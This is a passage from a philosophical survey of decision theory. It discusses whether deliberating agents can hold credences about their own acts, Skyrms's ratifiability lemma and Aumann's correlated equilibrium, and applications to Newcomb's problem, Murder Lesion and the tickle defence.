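Levi combines bets with a claim about options. He holds that if an agent is certain she won't do something, then it isn't an option for her, even if she believes it is in her power. Suppose A is worth 5 to her and B is worth 3, and she can pay 1 for a bet that returns 1 if she does A:

| | Take the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | 5 | 5 |
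| Do B | 2 | 3 |

She loses nothing by taking the bet and doing A, so she should be willing to pay up to the full prize for the bet. Her betting rate for A is then 1. If this is also her credence, she is certain that she will do A, and B is not open to her. The same reasoning removes every option worse than the best, so the instruction to choose the best option would never exclude anything. Levi thinks principles of rational choice must sometimes rule out an option the agent could have taken, so he gives up act credences.

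Rabinowicz replies that an agent may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them by itself. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he shouldn't accelerate. Likewise, an agent who doubts that she will do A shouldn't pay 1 for a bet on A with a prize of 1. Levi answers that doing A with the bet is one of her options by hypothesis, so she can't doubt that she will do A if she chooses it. If she considers the bet by itself, he says, she is no longer deciding between A and B, so there is no deliberation to crowd out prediction.

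Levi is right about what she should pay if she chooses the act and the bet together. But the price then shows only that she doesn't prefer B. Suppose B is also worth 5. She could pay 1 for a bet on A and do A, or pay 1 for a bet on B and do B, and lose nothing either way. By Levi's reasoning, her betting rate for each act is 1, yet she can't be certain of both. Rabinowicz makes the same objection, and Levi replies that no rational agent would pay the full prize for bets on both acts. But the objection requires only that she be willing to buy either one. Levi says his argument was always conditional on equating credences with betting rates, but the tied case is a good reason not to equate them.

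Levi's premise about open options is also doubtful. Hájek points out that a diner who is certain he will choose the red wine is still able to choose the white. Hájek also thinks an agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may have to deliberate to find out which option is rational, and until then the worse options remain possible as far as she knows. Levi could say that he means an ideal agent who sees the best option immediately. Hájek replies that such an agent doesn't deliberate, so her rationality would be what rules out deliberation.

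Hieronymi (2026), in the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, argues that a person can be certain of what she will do and still have to decide. Hieronymi distinguishes being uncertain about an outcome from thinking that it depends on one's decision. Someone whose genetic condition gives her a 30% chance of a fatal illness, whatever she does, is uncertain about the outcome but has no decision to make about it. Conversely, you may be certain that you will adopt a child because you trust a close friend who is confident that you will. But you don't yet see the reasons as the friend expects you to, so you have not decided, and whether you adopt still depends on your decision. Hieronymi thinks that your confidence in the friend could only grow as you came to see the reasons.

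In this example, the prediction agrees with what you have reason to do. That isn't possible in Death in Damascus. If the man trusted a friend's prediction that he would go to Aleppo, he would have a good reason to stay, and if he expected to act on that reason, he would have to doubt the prediction. Hieronymi's case therefore counts against the claim that certainty always closes a decision, but it doesn't show that the man could remain certain of his journey. The model of deliberation doesn't require this certainty, because in it he reaches a credence of 0.5 in each option, and both remain open even by Levi's standard.

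### Whether act credences do any work

Spohn also had a simpler argument. An agent chooses the act she likes best, and how much she likes an act depends on what she thinks would result from it and how much she would like those results. Her credence that she will perform the act plays no part, and nobody could work out that credence from her choices. Spohn concluded that a model of her decision should leave the credence out. Levi agrees, because he thinks the function of credences is to help an agent calculate expected values.

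Spohn's description fits most decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, but not Johnny's. Let *c* be Johnny's credence that he will push the button. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9*c*, so the expected value of pushing is 10 − 99*c*. This is 8.9 if *c* is 1/90 and −9.8 if *c* is 0.2. The value he expects from pushing therefore depends on how likely he thinks he is to push. Rabinowicz makes the same reply using Death in Damascus, and Hájek cites Skyrms's and Arntzenius's theories, in which deliberation largely consists of revising act credences.

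Hájek acknowledges that Spohn wrote before either theory existed. But a present-day sceptic could also reject them, arguing that the case for pushing a button shouldn't depend on Johnny's guess about whether he will push it. The example shows a role that act credences could play in deliberation, but whether they should play it depends on whether a causal theorist is right to value acts by unconditional credences in the states, even when the acts are evidence about those states.

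Rabinowicz suggests a more ordinary use for a credence about one's own act. If an option looks unattractive and the agent thinks she is very unlikely to choose it, she can reasonably spend less time on it. He also says that uselessness would be a poor reason to discard a credence. The agent may have had good evidence about what she would do before she began to deliberate, and starting to deliberate doesn't discredit it. A sceptic could say that she keeps the credence but has no access to it as a chooser. Rabinowicz asks why she would need to be cut off from it if it does no harm.

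The step from "idle" to "absent" is also weak. Hájek quotes Edward Elliott's comparison with an agent's preferences among states of the world. In standard decision theory, these preferences make no difference to her choice, because she can't influence which state obtains, but she still has them. Someone at a picnic, for example, can prefer sunshine to rain without being able to choose the weather.

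### The cost of gaps

Hájek thinks the strong thesis also has unacceptable consequences for belief. Suppose that in the afternoon you are 50% confident that you will have red wine with dinner. According to the thesis, this credence vanishes when you begin to deliberate at seven, and you have a credence again once you have decided. You lose the first credence without getting new evidence, although on the usual Bayesian view only evidence should change credences. The thesis also conflicts with the principle that your credence now should equal your expectation of your later credence, since in the afternoon you know that you will have none at seven.

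An agent who has no credences about her own acts must also lack credences about other things. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no credence about whether he will go there, he can have none about whether she will worry. He would also have to give up comparisons that seem obvious, such as a deliberating diner's judgment that he is more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port.

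Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps in credence are familiar. (Their title plays on Hájek's acronym for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) They imagine a detective, Marple, who is 75% confident before lunch that the butler is guilty. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking about it. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, but she doesn't have a new credence yet. An airport arrivals board has a similar gap while its flaps are turning. Liu and Price regard deliberation as another kind of updating that takes time, so they think Hájek's objections would count equally against any realistic account of how people revise their beliefs.

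Marple, however, suspends her old credence because she has new evidence, and the diner may have none. Liu and Price accept this difference and offer a deeper explanation from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe that it will rain, you normally think about the weather and not about your own psychology. Philosophers call this feature of first-person thought *transparency*. Moran holds that a person deciding what to do treats the question "What will I do?" in the same way, by considering what there is reason to do.

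Liu and Price give the example of a guesthouse owner who asks whether you will have toast with your breakfast, and also whether you expect to order toast. If you are still deciding, her second question amounts to the first. You could try to answer it from what you ordered at past breakfasts, or by asking your phone to predict your order, but you would not be answering as the person responsible for the choice. Liu and Price conclude that deliberation excludes a credence about one's own act that rests on such evidence. They allow that an old credence may remain as a record, and that an agent can form a new one by deliberating tentatively. They think much of the dispute comes from different uses of "credence", "deliberation" and "agent".

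Vavova (*Deliberation and Prediction*, 2016) also thinks that Hájek refutes some of the arguments but misses the most plausible version of the view. For Vavova, the issue is whether a deliberating agent can rationally take account of evidence about what she is likely to do. The agent might have a duty to set such evidence aside even if having a credence about her own act is harmless.

### Beliefs that the agent can make true

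Levi had long criticised causal decision theory for requiring agents to predict their own acts, and he reviewed Joyce's book on the theory in 2000. In *Levi on Causal Decision Theory* (2002), Joyce replies that the theory requires no such predictions and that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. According to Liu and Price, Joyce follows David Velleman in regarding intentions as a kind of belief that justifies itself.

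A belief about the weather needs evidence because believing that it will rain doesn't make it rain. An agent's belief about her own act can be different. Suppose the man in Damascus has always run away from danger, which is good evidence that he will leave. If he nevertheless settles on staying, and his decisions are normally effective, he has good grounds for believing that he will stay, because settling on an act is what makes him do it. Hájek, following Joyce, says that an agent's volition screens off the evidence that onlookers would use to predict her. Huw Price had argued that an agent has no evidence about her choice from her own point of view, whereas on Joyce's account she has better evidence than anyone else because she produces it.

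This idea explains why an agent can predict an act and still regard it as up to her. It also makes sense of the step in Skyrms's model where she becomes more confident that she will perform an act because it looks better than the status quo. If her confidence is only a forecast, that step relies on her having learned that she tends to do what looks better. On Joyce's account, her higher credence can also be a partly formed intention.

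Joyce says that it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." Liu and Price infer that he and Levi agree about how an agent weighs her options, since neither gives her credences about her own acts a role at that stage. They develop this reading in a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*.

The reading fits Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better by 1 however likely Mary thinks she is to do it. It is harder to apply to Murder Lesion. You might reason that you are likely to shoot, so you probably have the lesion, so your shot would probably miss. This reasoning avoids the fallacy that Joyce condemns, because your credence in shooting is evidence about what shooting would cause. Joyce says that causal decision theorists often speak as if all information about act probabilities were irrelevant, which he considers a mistake. He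 demands that you use all relevant information before you act, and here that includes how likely you are to shoot.

If Liu and Price are right about transparency, much of Skyrms's model could still be kept. Your credence in shooting rose from 0.24 to 0.294 when you compared shooting with refraining, so the new figure comes partly from your own deliberation. The starting figure of 0.24, however, came from the rates at which you expected to shoot with and without the lesion, and Liu and Price exclude predictions of this kind. You could start from another figure and, with small enough steps, still reach the same equilibrium of 9/28. But if you hold fixed your credence in shooting given the lesion, as in the second method of updating that Joyce considers, you rely on the excluded kind of evidence at every step.

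### What survives without act credences

If the strong thesis is true, Jeffrey's evidential theory fails as he stated it, because it gives a probability to every proposition, including those that describe the agent's acts. An evidential theorist can recover most of it. The formula for V(A) contains P(K|A) but not P(A), and she can treat the conditional credence as basic instead of defining it as P(K and A)/P(A). Hájek favours this approach for independent reasons. For example, even if an agent has no credence in a proposition G, her credence in G given G should be 1. Rabinowicz adds that the agent cannot have definite credences both in the states given the acts and in the acts given the states, because together these determine how likely the acts are, as Jeffrey found in Newcomb's problem.

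Causal decision theory loses more, because the man in Damascus would have no credence about the book, and so neither city would have a causal expected utility for him. Joyce is right that the formula for U(A) doesn't mention act credences, but in problems like this one it uses credences about states, and those imply act credences. Mary can still see that taking both boxes is better, even if she has no credence about what is in box A.

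Levi concludes, more radically, that Mary doesn't face a proper decision problem in Newcomb's case, and that such cases can't show a conflict between causal decision theory and its rivals. He takes the usual description to mean that Mary is almost certain to make a given choice if the predictor has predicted it. To work out how likely each prediction is given her choice, one also needs unconditional probabilities for the predictions, and together these imply probabilities for her acts. The argument fails if Mary begins with credences in the predictions *given* her acts, as when the predictor is 90% reliable whichever choice she makes, because those credences imply nothing about how likely she is to take one box.

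Spohn later took a different view of that problem, arguing in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box. An ordinary decision model describes the agent's options, beliefs and desires, but doesn't treat her having those beliefs and desires as a cause of what she does. Spohn adds a *reflexive* model, which represents her act as an effect of her decision situation, meaning her beliefs, desires and intentions. The predictor's forecast can be another effect of the same situation. Mary can then compare the decision situations she might be in by their effects. A situation that leads her to take only box A also tends to lead the predictor to put $10 there, so it is worth 9 to her, while one that leads her to take both boxes is worth 2.

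Causal theorists who take both boxes will object that the predictor made his forecast before Mary sat down to choose, and that she can't change what he based it on by taking one box. Spohn's comparison shows which decision situation it would be better to have been in. To make this a reason for taking one box, Spohn has to explain why she should now act as the better situation would have led her to act, even though she would get $1 more by taking both. The reflexive model also departs from Spohn's early picture of the agent, because it has her consider what causes her own choice.

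The strong thesis conflicts with an assumption in Robert Aumann's 1987 argument that rational players reach a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's act may depend on a signal. Aumann assumes that the players share prior probabilities for every combination of acts, which gives each player a probability for her own act. Rabinowicz doubts that the thesis would do great damage to game theory in general, but says he doesn't know whether Aumann's result could survive it.

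A sceptic about self-prediction can still use Skyrms's version of ratifiability, because the test uses only utilities and credences in the states given the supposed act. The man in Damascus can find that Aleppo fails the test without any opinion about how likely he is to go there. Levi could object that if the man were certain of going to Aleppo, staying would not be open to him. But the man only has to suppose that he goes to Aleppo and judge what staying would bring on that supposition, which he can do while both cities are still open to him. The sceptic can keep Gallow's graded rule for the same reason. She can't fall back on maximising causal expected utility by her present credences, so she needs some other way to choose when no option is ratifiable.

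Skyrms's loop can't run on conditional credences alone, because the agent needs credences in her acts both to calculate the status quo value and to update her credences in the states. A sceptic could still calculate where the loop would have ended. In Murder Lesion, the payoffs and the conditional credences give an equilibrium credence in shooting of 9/28, even if nobody has that credence. But Arntzenius judges an agent by her credences in her acts at the end of deliberation. If she has no such credences until she has chosen, she can't be in the undecided equilibrium that his theory recommends to Johnny.

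## What the agent must know about herself

Even if a deliberating agent has credences about her own acts, she needs to know more about herself to use them as Skyrms's model requires. At each step she has to know what her options are currently worth to her, and to treat that as a guide to what she will do. Skyrms proves that if she has this knowledge in full, so that she is certain she will do whatever has the highest causal expected utility when the time comes, then she must already be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act.

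### The ratifiability lemma

Skyrms imagines an agent who will make an observation before she chooses. She gives some credence to each of its finitely many possible results. She will condition on the result and then do the act with the highest causal expected utility. She knows all this, and she knows which act she would pick in a tie. So, in her view, each result settles what she will do.

For example, she might be about to hear a weather forecast. She thinks it is equally likely to be "clear", "cloudy" or "stormy", and the chance of rain after these forecasts is 10%, 40% and 90% respectively. Carrying an umbrella lowers her utility by 1 unit in any weather, and being caught in the rain without one lowers it by 5. An umbrella is worth carrying if rain is more than 20% likely, so she knows she will carry one after "cloudy" or "stormy" and leave it at home after "clear".

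The proof has four steps:

1. Take any act A that she gives some credence. There must be at least one result after which she would do A, and after every such result A is at least as good as any other act.
2. She would do A after those results and no others. Supposing that she does A therefore amounts to supposing that she gets one of those results.
3. The value of any act on that supposition is a weighted average of its values after the separate results.
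4. A is at least as good as B after each of the results, so it is at least as good on average. That means U(A|A) ≥ U(B|A) for every alternative B, and A is ratifiable.

An unratifiable act must therefore have credence 0. Since she has finitely many acts, she is certain that she will do a ratifiable one.

In the example, supposing she carries the umbrella, rain is 65% likely, so carrying it is worth −1 and leaving it −3.25. Supposing she leaves it, rain is 10% likely, so leaving it is worth −0.5 and carrying it −1. Both acts are ratifiable because each is the better option on the supposition that she chooses it. Her umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but before she hears the forecast, her carrying it is evidence of rain because it is evidence that she will have heard a forecast of rain.

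Skyrms points out that the observation can consist of just thinking, if thinking produces new information. The proof also covers an observation with only one possible result, from which the agent learns nothing. In that case she must already be certain that she will perform a particular act, and that act must already be the best.

### Correlated equilibrium

Skyrms finds this reasoning in a theorem about games by Aumann (1987), although Aumann didn't isolate the idea of ratifiability or draw on the philosophical literature about it. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* starts from a doubt about Nash equilibrium. A player has reason to play her part in one only if she expects the others to play theirs, and it is unclear why she should expect this. Aumann wanted to derive an equilibrium from the assumption that the players maximise expected utility and that this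 is common knowledge, meaning that they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on.

The equilibrium he derives is more general than Nash's. Suppose a chance device selects a combination of acts, using probabilities that the players know, and privately tells each player her own part. The arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey. Aumann illustrates it with the game of chicken, in which each player can yield or dare:

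| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the device picks one of the three combinations that don't pay 0, 0, each with equal probability. If it tells Row to yield, she thinks Column is equally likely to yield or dare, so yielding is worth 4 to her and daring 3.5. If it tells her to dare, she knows that Column will yield, so daring is worth 7 and yielding 6. She obeys either way, and by symmetry so does Column. Each player's expected payoff is 5, compared with about 4.67 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomise.

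Aumann's theorem uses the players' private information in place of such a device. Each player chooses the best act given her private information and knows which act she is choosing. Aumann proves that if the players also began with the same prior probabilities, their acts are distributed as in a correlated equilibrium. In Skyrms's reconstruction, each player treats the other players' acts as the states. By the lemma, she is certain that she will do a ratifiable act. So if someone told her which act she was going to do, she would have no reason to change it, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium. If the players already know what they are all going to do, they are in a Nash equilibrium.

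It may seem odd that a player's own choice helps her guess what the others will do. Aumann replies that she is really conditioning on the information that leads her to make the choice, not on the choice itself. He includes her choice in the description of the world because the other players are uncertain about it, and says that the model takes the standpoint of an outside observer. This reply could satisfy someone who denies that an agent has credences about her own acts while deliberating, since an observer may still have credences about those acts. It doesn't help with Skyrms's reconstruction, where the player herself has these credences.

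The result would also be weaker without the shared prior. Aumann gives a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, and the only sensible pair of strategies gives 1 to one player and −1 to the other. If their priors may differ, both can maximise expected utility while each expects to win 3 from the other. The players' common knowledge may also change. Skyrms says in his book, in a passage quoted in Pacuit's *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, that deliberation itself can preserve, create or destroy common knowledge.

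### How much the lemma assumes

Aumann calls it a "modest assumption" that each player knows which action she chooses. Skyrms agrees that such assumptions look modest, but shows that they have dramatic consequences when an agent holds them before she decides.

In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable act is taking both boxes. If Mary knows that she will maximise causal expected utility, she must be certain from the start that she will take both. Taking one box then has credence 0, so its evidential expected utility, V(A alone), is undefined. The evidential and causal rules therefore can't conflict for her, and Skyrms says that cases like the Nice Demon are now the troublesome ones for Jeffrey. This doesn't support taking both boxes, because Mary's certainty comes from knowing that she follows the causal rule. An agent who knew that she followed the evidential rule would be just as certain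 that she would take only one.

The Mean Demon, who fines the agent 50 for Act 1 or 100 for Act 2 if he predicted it, is worse, because no credences satisfy the assumptions. She trusts him completely, so if *x* is her credence that she will do Act 1, the acts are worth

U(Act 1) = −50*x*

U(Act 2) = −100(1 − *x*)

If *x* is below 2/3, Act 1 is better. She knows that she will do the better act, so *x* must be 1. If *x* is above 2/3, Act 2 is better, so *x* must be 0. If *x* is exactly 2/3, the acts tie at about −33.3, but she knows how she would break the tie, so *x* must again be 1 or 0. Every value of *x* leads to a contradiction.

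Skyrms then removes her knowledge of how she would break ties. Credences of 2/3 in Act 1 and 1/3 in Act 2 are now consistent, because both acts are best, so in knowing that she will do a best act she knows only that she will do one of the two. No other credences are consistent. She also cannot expect an observation to change them, because any result that moved *x* away from 2/3 would make one act uniquely best and bring back the contradiction. If she noticed that she always settles ties by taking the first option listed, she could no longer be sure that she would maximise expected utility. She might still do so without knowing it, and maximising expected utility, unlike knowing that she will, is compatible with any value of *x*.

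Credences of 2/3 and 1/3 are also her deliberational equilibrium. In general, if an agent expects no more information and knows that she will do an act with the highest causal expected utility, she can give positive credence only to acts that already have it. Those acts then have equal expected utility and no other act has more, which is the definition of an equilibrium. So, under these conditions, Arntzenius's claim that an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium follows without Skyrms's account of how she gets there.

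### Johnny's initial credences

This affects the standard objection to causal decision theory from the Psychopath Button. Johnny begins with a credence of 1/90 that he will push, and he judges pushing to be worth 8.9 more than not pushing. If he knew that he would do what he judged best, he would be certain that he would push, and so 90% confident that he was a psychopath. Schwarz (2021) concludes in *CDT for reflective agents* that, from the causal theorist's point of view, you could be in this situation only if you believed that you were irrational. He doubts that the norms for ideal agents apply straightforwardly to someone who believes this. He compares a person who never makes a mistake when finding prime factors but falsely believes that she often does. It isn't obvious how confident she should be in her latest answer.

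A critic could say that Johnny needn't think himself irrational, because he may not have worked out yet what pushing is worth. That reasonably describes his credences before he deliberates. But those credences then leave out something he is about to learn, so they are a weak basis for judging what he should do according to causal decision theory.

Schwarz uses the same idea against an argument by Arif Ahmed. Call the usual button A, and suppose that only a psychopath would push it. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pushing it is not evidence of being one, and it costs a small fee:

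| | You are a psychopath | You are not |
|---|---|---|
| Push A | −90 | 10 |
| Push B | −91 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

In a choice between B and doing nothing, everyone agrees that you should push B. In a choice between A and B, a causal theorist pushes A, which is better by 1 in either state. Ahmed infers that the causal theorist must also prefer A to doing nothing. Schwarz replies that A's value depends on your other options, because they affect what you expect yourself to do. If you must push A or B, you should be confident that you will push A and therefore that you are a psychopath, which makes A worth about −90. If the only alternative to A is doing nothing, your equilibrium credence in pushing A is 10%, and A is worth 0. With all three options, you should still be 10% inclined to push A and 90% inclined to do nothing, because B is then worth only −1.

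The reply works only for an agent whose beliefs respond to her own reasoning. Schwarz also describes an agent whose beliefs don't, and who finds out what she will do by watching herself do it. In Johnny's place, she would value pushing at 8.9 until she saw her finger on the button. Her decision would be stable, and under the causal rule she should push. Schwarz thinks real agents are not like this, and ideally rational ones probably aren't either.

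### Knowing what the options are worth

An agent can know exactly what she believes and wants and still not know what her options are worth. Spencer and Wells (2019), in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, imagine a firefighter who can enter a burning building by the left, middle or right door. On the way, she calculates the causal expected utility of each door from her beliefs about where the residents are, and writes the results on a card. When she arrives, the card is gone, and everyone inside will die if she stops to repeat the calculation. She remembers that the middle door was worth 9, and that one of the others was worth 10 and the other 0, but not which was which.

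The card would have told her that the right door was worth 10. Her beliefs about the residents haven't changed, so the right door still has the highest causal expected utility. Spencer and Wells say she must nevertheless take the middle one. They suggest she should average over her hypotheses about the causal expected utilities. If she thinks it equally likely that the 10 belonged to the left or the right door, each of those is worth 5 on average and the middle door 9. She could be unsure of these averages too, and would then need to average again, so the series has no natural end.

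Skyrms's model is supposed to describe deliberation by someone who gains information by thinking, so one can't easily defend it by saying that decision theory is only for ideal agents, who never need a card. The model begins with a calculation that the firefighter has no time to make. The ratifiability lemma doesn't apply to her either, since she can't be certain that she will maximise causal expected utility when she can't tell which door maximises it.

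### Doing what looks best

The model also assumes that when an agent learns that an act looks better than the status quo, she becomes more confident that she will do it. This is reasonable if her conclusions usually move her to act. But suppose that in Joyce's second version of Murder Lesion, you know from long experience that your conclusions don't move you to act, at least when the act is dangerous. You start out 24% confident that you will shoot and 20% confident that you have the lesion, and you work out that shooting is worth 2. This gives you no evidence about what you will do, so both credences stay the same and your deliberation ends at once, without reaching equilibrium.

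The problem is worse if you know that you lose your nerve whenever an act starts to look attractive. Finding that shooting is worth 2 then makes you less confident that you will shoot, and so less confident that you have the lesion. That makes shooting look better still, which further lowers your confidence that you will shoot. If this goes on, you end up certain that you will refrain, with a credence of 1/19 in the lesion, even though shooting is then worth about 7.9.

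One way around these examples is Joyce's view that a higher credence in an act can be a partly formed intention. Your record of timidity then needn't settle what you believe you will do. But this only moves the assumption, because you now have to trust that an intention, once formed, will produce the act.

### Carrying out a decision

The second step of the lemma's proof depends on that trust. If the agent sometimes does A by mistake, supposing that she does A no longer amounts to supposing that she got a result that made A best. Suppose Mary is sure that she will decide to take both boxes but thinks there is one chance in a hundred that her hand will take only box A. She then has some credence in an unratifiable act, so V(A alone) is defined again. If the predictor foresees slips as well as he foresees choices, V(A alone) is 9, against 2 for taking both, so even this slight doubt makes the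 two rules conflict again.

Spencer and Wells hold that an agent must be certain that she will choose an option if she decides to, and therefore identify options with decisions. Mullen also takes options to be decisions, but recognises that an agent may be uncertain of her ability to decide. Someone on a high diving board, for example, may not know whether she can bring herself to decide to jump. To deal with such cases, Mullen treats options as counterfactuals rather than as anything like actions.

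### When the correlation is nearly perfect

An agent may also doubt her control because of what she knows about people like her. In a modified version of Murder Lesion, 99% of people with the lesion shoot, 1% of people without it do, and the agent is 20% confident that she has it. If she holds these figures fixed, and nothing she resolves changes her opinion about the lesion, her credence that she will shoot is always 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.206. However firmly she resolves to shoot, she still thinks she probably won't. Joyce replies to objections based on near-perfect correlations by arguing that the agent may then stop seeing the act as up to her. If she does, she has no decision to make, so causal decision theory can't recommend the wrong act.

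How much this reply covers depends on what the agent takes to be fixed. You might instead treat your resolution as strong evidence about the lesion. On the same figures, becoming certain you will shoot raises your credence in the lesion to about 0.96. Shooting is then bad news, but still up to you. Mary can take the same view of even a perfect predictor, whose forecast is right because of how she is disposed to choose. Joyce accepts cases of that kind. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that Joyce has argued at length that free choice is compatible with the conditions of Newcomb's problem.

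Neal argues that near-perfect prediction raises a different doubt, because a predictor could achieve it only by simulating the chooser's thoughts in detail. Functionalism holds that having a mind depends on how one's internal states work, not on what they are made of, so on this view the simulation would be conscious too. Mary could not tell whether she was the person in front of the boxes or the simulation the predictor was using to decide how to fill them. If she is the simulation, her choice *does* affect what is in box A.

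Let *s* be Mary's credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she cares only about what the real Mary wins. With the sums used earlier, if she is the simulation, taking box A alone gains the real Mary $10. If she is real, it loses her $1. By the causal rule, she should take one box if 10*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, which means *s* is above 1/11. Neal likewise concludes that both theories recommend one box in such a case. He acknowledges that some people will say it is no longer Newcomb's problem, and they have a point, since Mary was supposed to know that she couldn't influence the contents. But if he is right about how such a predictor must work, she can't know both that she has no such influence and that the predictor is almost never wrong.

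### Free deliberation with time to finish

Joyce's argument for deliberating all the way to equilibrium assumes that thinking is free and keeps producing useful information. The mathematics behind it is a comparison that Skyrms sets out between choosing now and making a free observation first. If the agent chooses now, she gets the value of the act that is best on her present credences:

max over A of Σ P(K) u(A,K)

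If she observes first, she can expect the average, over the possible results *e*, of the value of whichever act is best after each:

Σ P(*e*) [max over A of Σ P(K|*e*) u(A,K)]

The second quantity is never smaller, because she can always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. For the woman with the umbrella, choosing now is worth −1, since she would carry it. If she waits for the forecast, she gets −0.5 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, an average of about −0.83. Hearing the forecast is worthwhile if any loss from waiting is less than about 0.17. The firefighter's calculation would tell her which door was best, but everyone in the building would die while she did it.

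This comparison supports deliberation about one's own act less than it may seem to, because it holds only if the agent's present credence in each state equals the average of the credences she might end up with. The umbrella example meets this condition because the three possible credences in rain average 0.47, her present credence. In Joyce's second version of Murder Lesion, deliberation always takes your credence in the lesion from 0.2 to 0.25. If you can foresee this, thinking further is not like hearing a forecast. By your present credences, shooting now is worth 2 and an end state in which you are 9/28 likely to shoot is worth only 0.64, so you would expect to do worse by deliberating further.

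Joyce could answer that you were never entitled to act on a credence of 0.2, because it didn't reflect evidence you already had about what you were likely to do. That is a good answer, and it agrees with Schwarz's view of Johnny. But it defends deliberation as a way of correcting a mistake, and no longer relies on the result about free observations.

The agent in Newcomb's problem needs time to think for a separate reason. Neal makes ample time after the predictor has filled the boxes a condition of the problem, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction. He therefore rejects a proposal to build a predictor from brain recordings that reveal a decision some 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, since someone with less than half a second between the prediction and the choice cannot deliberate.

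### Stable access

Spencer and Wells use considerations like these to propose a condition that a quantity must meet to matter to rational choice. An agent has *access* to a quantity if there is some option that she is in a position to know maximises it. Her access is *stable* if she would still be in a position to know this on the supposition that she chooses that option. For causal expected utility, stable access means that some option is both best by her present credences and ratifiable, and that nothing stops her from working this out.

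Mary has stable access, because she knows that taking both boxes is best and would still know it if she supposed that she was taking them. The firefighter has no access. The man in Damascus can calculate at any moment which city is better, but the answer changes if he supposes that he will go there. Spencer and Wells argue that a quantity can guide a choice only if the agent can know both which option she will choose and that this option maximises the quantity. Without stable access, either her choice surprises her or she expects to choose something that isn't best. They conclude that she must maximise causal expected utility if she has stable access to it, and that otherwise facts about it have no bearing on what she should do.

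This differs from requiring her to choose a ratifiable act. In the shell game, only shell F is ratifiable, so a ratificationist always requires her to take F for its $1. Spencer and Wells's rule requires her to take F only if she is already highly confident that she will. Otherwise, F is not the best shell by her present credences, and she lacks stable access. Spencer and Wells think ratificationists are wrong to treat ratifiability as something that makes an option better.

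Their rule needs a supplement for cases where it gives no recommendation. One is the Frustrator, where one of the two risky boxes always has the highest causal expected utility but neither is ratifiable. Spencer and Wells say the agent should take the sure $40. They propose that she maximise whichever expected value, among those to which she has stable access, tracks causal differences most finely. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that the case raises no problem for causal decision theory that Death in Damascus didn't already raise.

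Spencer and Wells give another example, in which four boxes stand in a row. The two in the middle are transparent and hold $9 each. One of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other is empty. A reliable predictor put the $10 at the right-hand end if he expected the agent to choose either box on the left, and at the left-hand end if he expected her to choose either box on the right. She believes she will take the middle-left box, so she believes, correctly, that the $10 is at the right-hand end. Spencer and Wells allow that she may even know this, but they still say she must take one of the middle boxes, because if she supposed she was reaching for the right-hand end, she would expect to find it empty.

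A strict causal theorist will say that she should take the $10, since she knows where it is and can't move it by reaching for it. Rabinowicz said much the same about traveller X, who thought Y would go left and knew he couldn't change where Y went. But the agent's only reason for thinking the $10 is on the right is that she expects to choose a box on the left, so if she reaches for the $10, she loses her evidence that it is there.

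## When the agent's inclinations carry the evidence

The agent in front of the four boxes used her own expected choice as evidence about where the $10 was. If agents can generally learn from their inclinations in this way, they may know so much by the time they act that the act gives them no further evidence, in which case the evidential and causal rules would agree. Causal theorists also need to know how much an agent can learn this way, because the agent's credences in the states depend on it in problems such as Murder Lesion.

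### The tickle defence

Suppose Mary feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the predictor has put $10 in box A. Once she has checked for it, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box (the tickle screens off her act from the state), so an evidential theorist would take both boxes. Huttegger uses this example to explain the tickle defence of evidential decision theory, according to which real agents have a signal like this.

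The defence is more plausible for Fisher's hypothesis of a gene that promotes both smoking and cancer. Suppose half of all people have the gene. A fifth of those people get cancer, and nobody without the gene does. The gene promotes smoking by producing a craving, which 90% of people with the gene have, compared with 10% of people without it. People with the craving smoke and the others don't. A woman who hasn't yet noticed whether she has the craving values smoking at 5 and cancer at −100.

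If she smokes, she is 90% likely to have the gene, so V(smoke) = 5 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = −13. If she doesn't, she is 10% likely to have it, so V(not smoke) = −0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = −2. Evidential decision theory tells her not to smoke. But she can check for the craving first:

| | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Before she checks | −13 | −2 |
| She finds the craving | −13 | −18 |
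| She finds no craving | 3 | −2 |

Whatever she finds, her credence in the gene is then the same whether or not she smokes, so smoking is better by 5. The causal theorist recommended smoking by the same margin from the start.

### Eells's metatickle

Not every hidden cause produces a craving. Ellery Eells argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that a rational agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which later writers call a *metatickle*, can take the craving's place. He assumed that the act and the state have a common cause, such as the gene, and that this cause can influence a rational person's act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best.

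Let C be the common cause and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in steps close to these:

1. C influences the act A only through T, so P(A|T and C) = P(A|T and not C).
2. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so once the agent knows T, doing A is no evidence about C.
3. The act was evidence about the state K only because it was evidence about C. So P(K|A and T) = P(K|T).

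An agent who knows T therefore uses the same weights in V(A) as in U(A), and the two rules agree.

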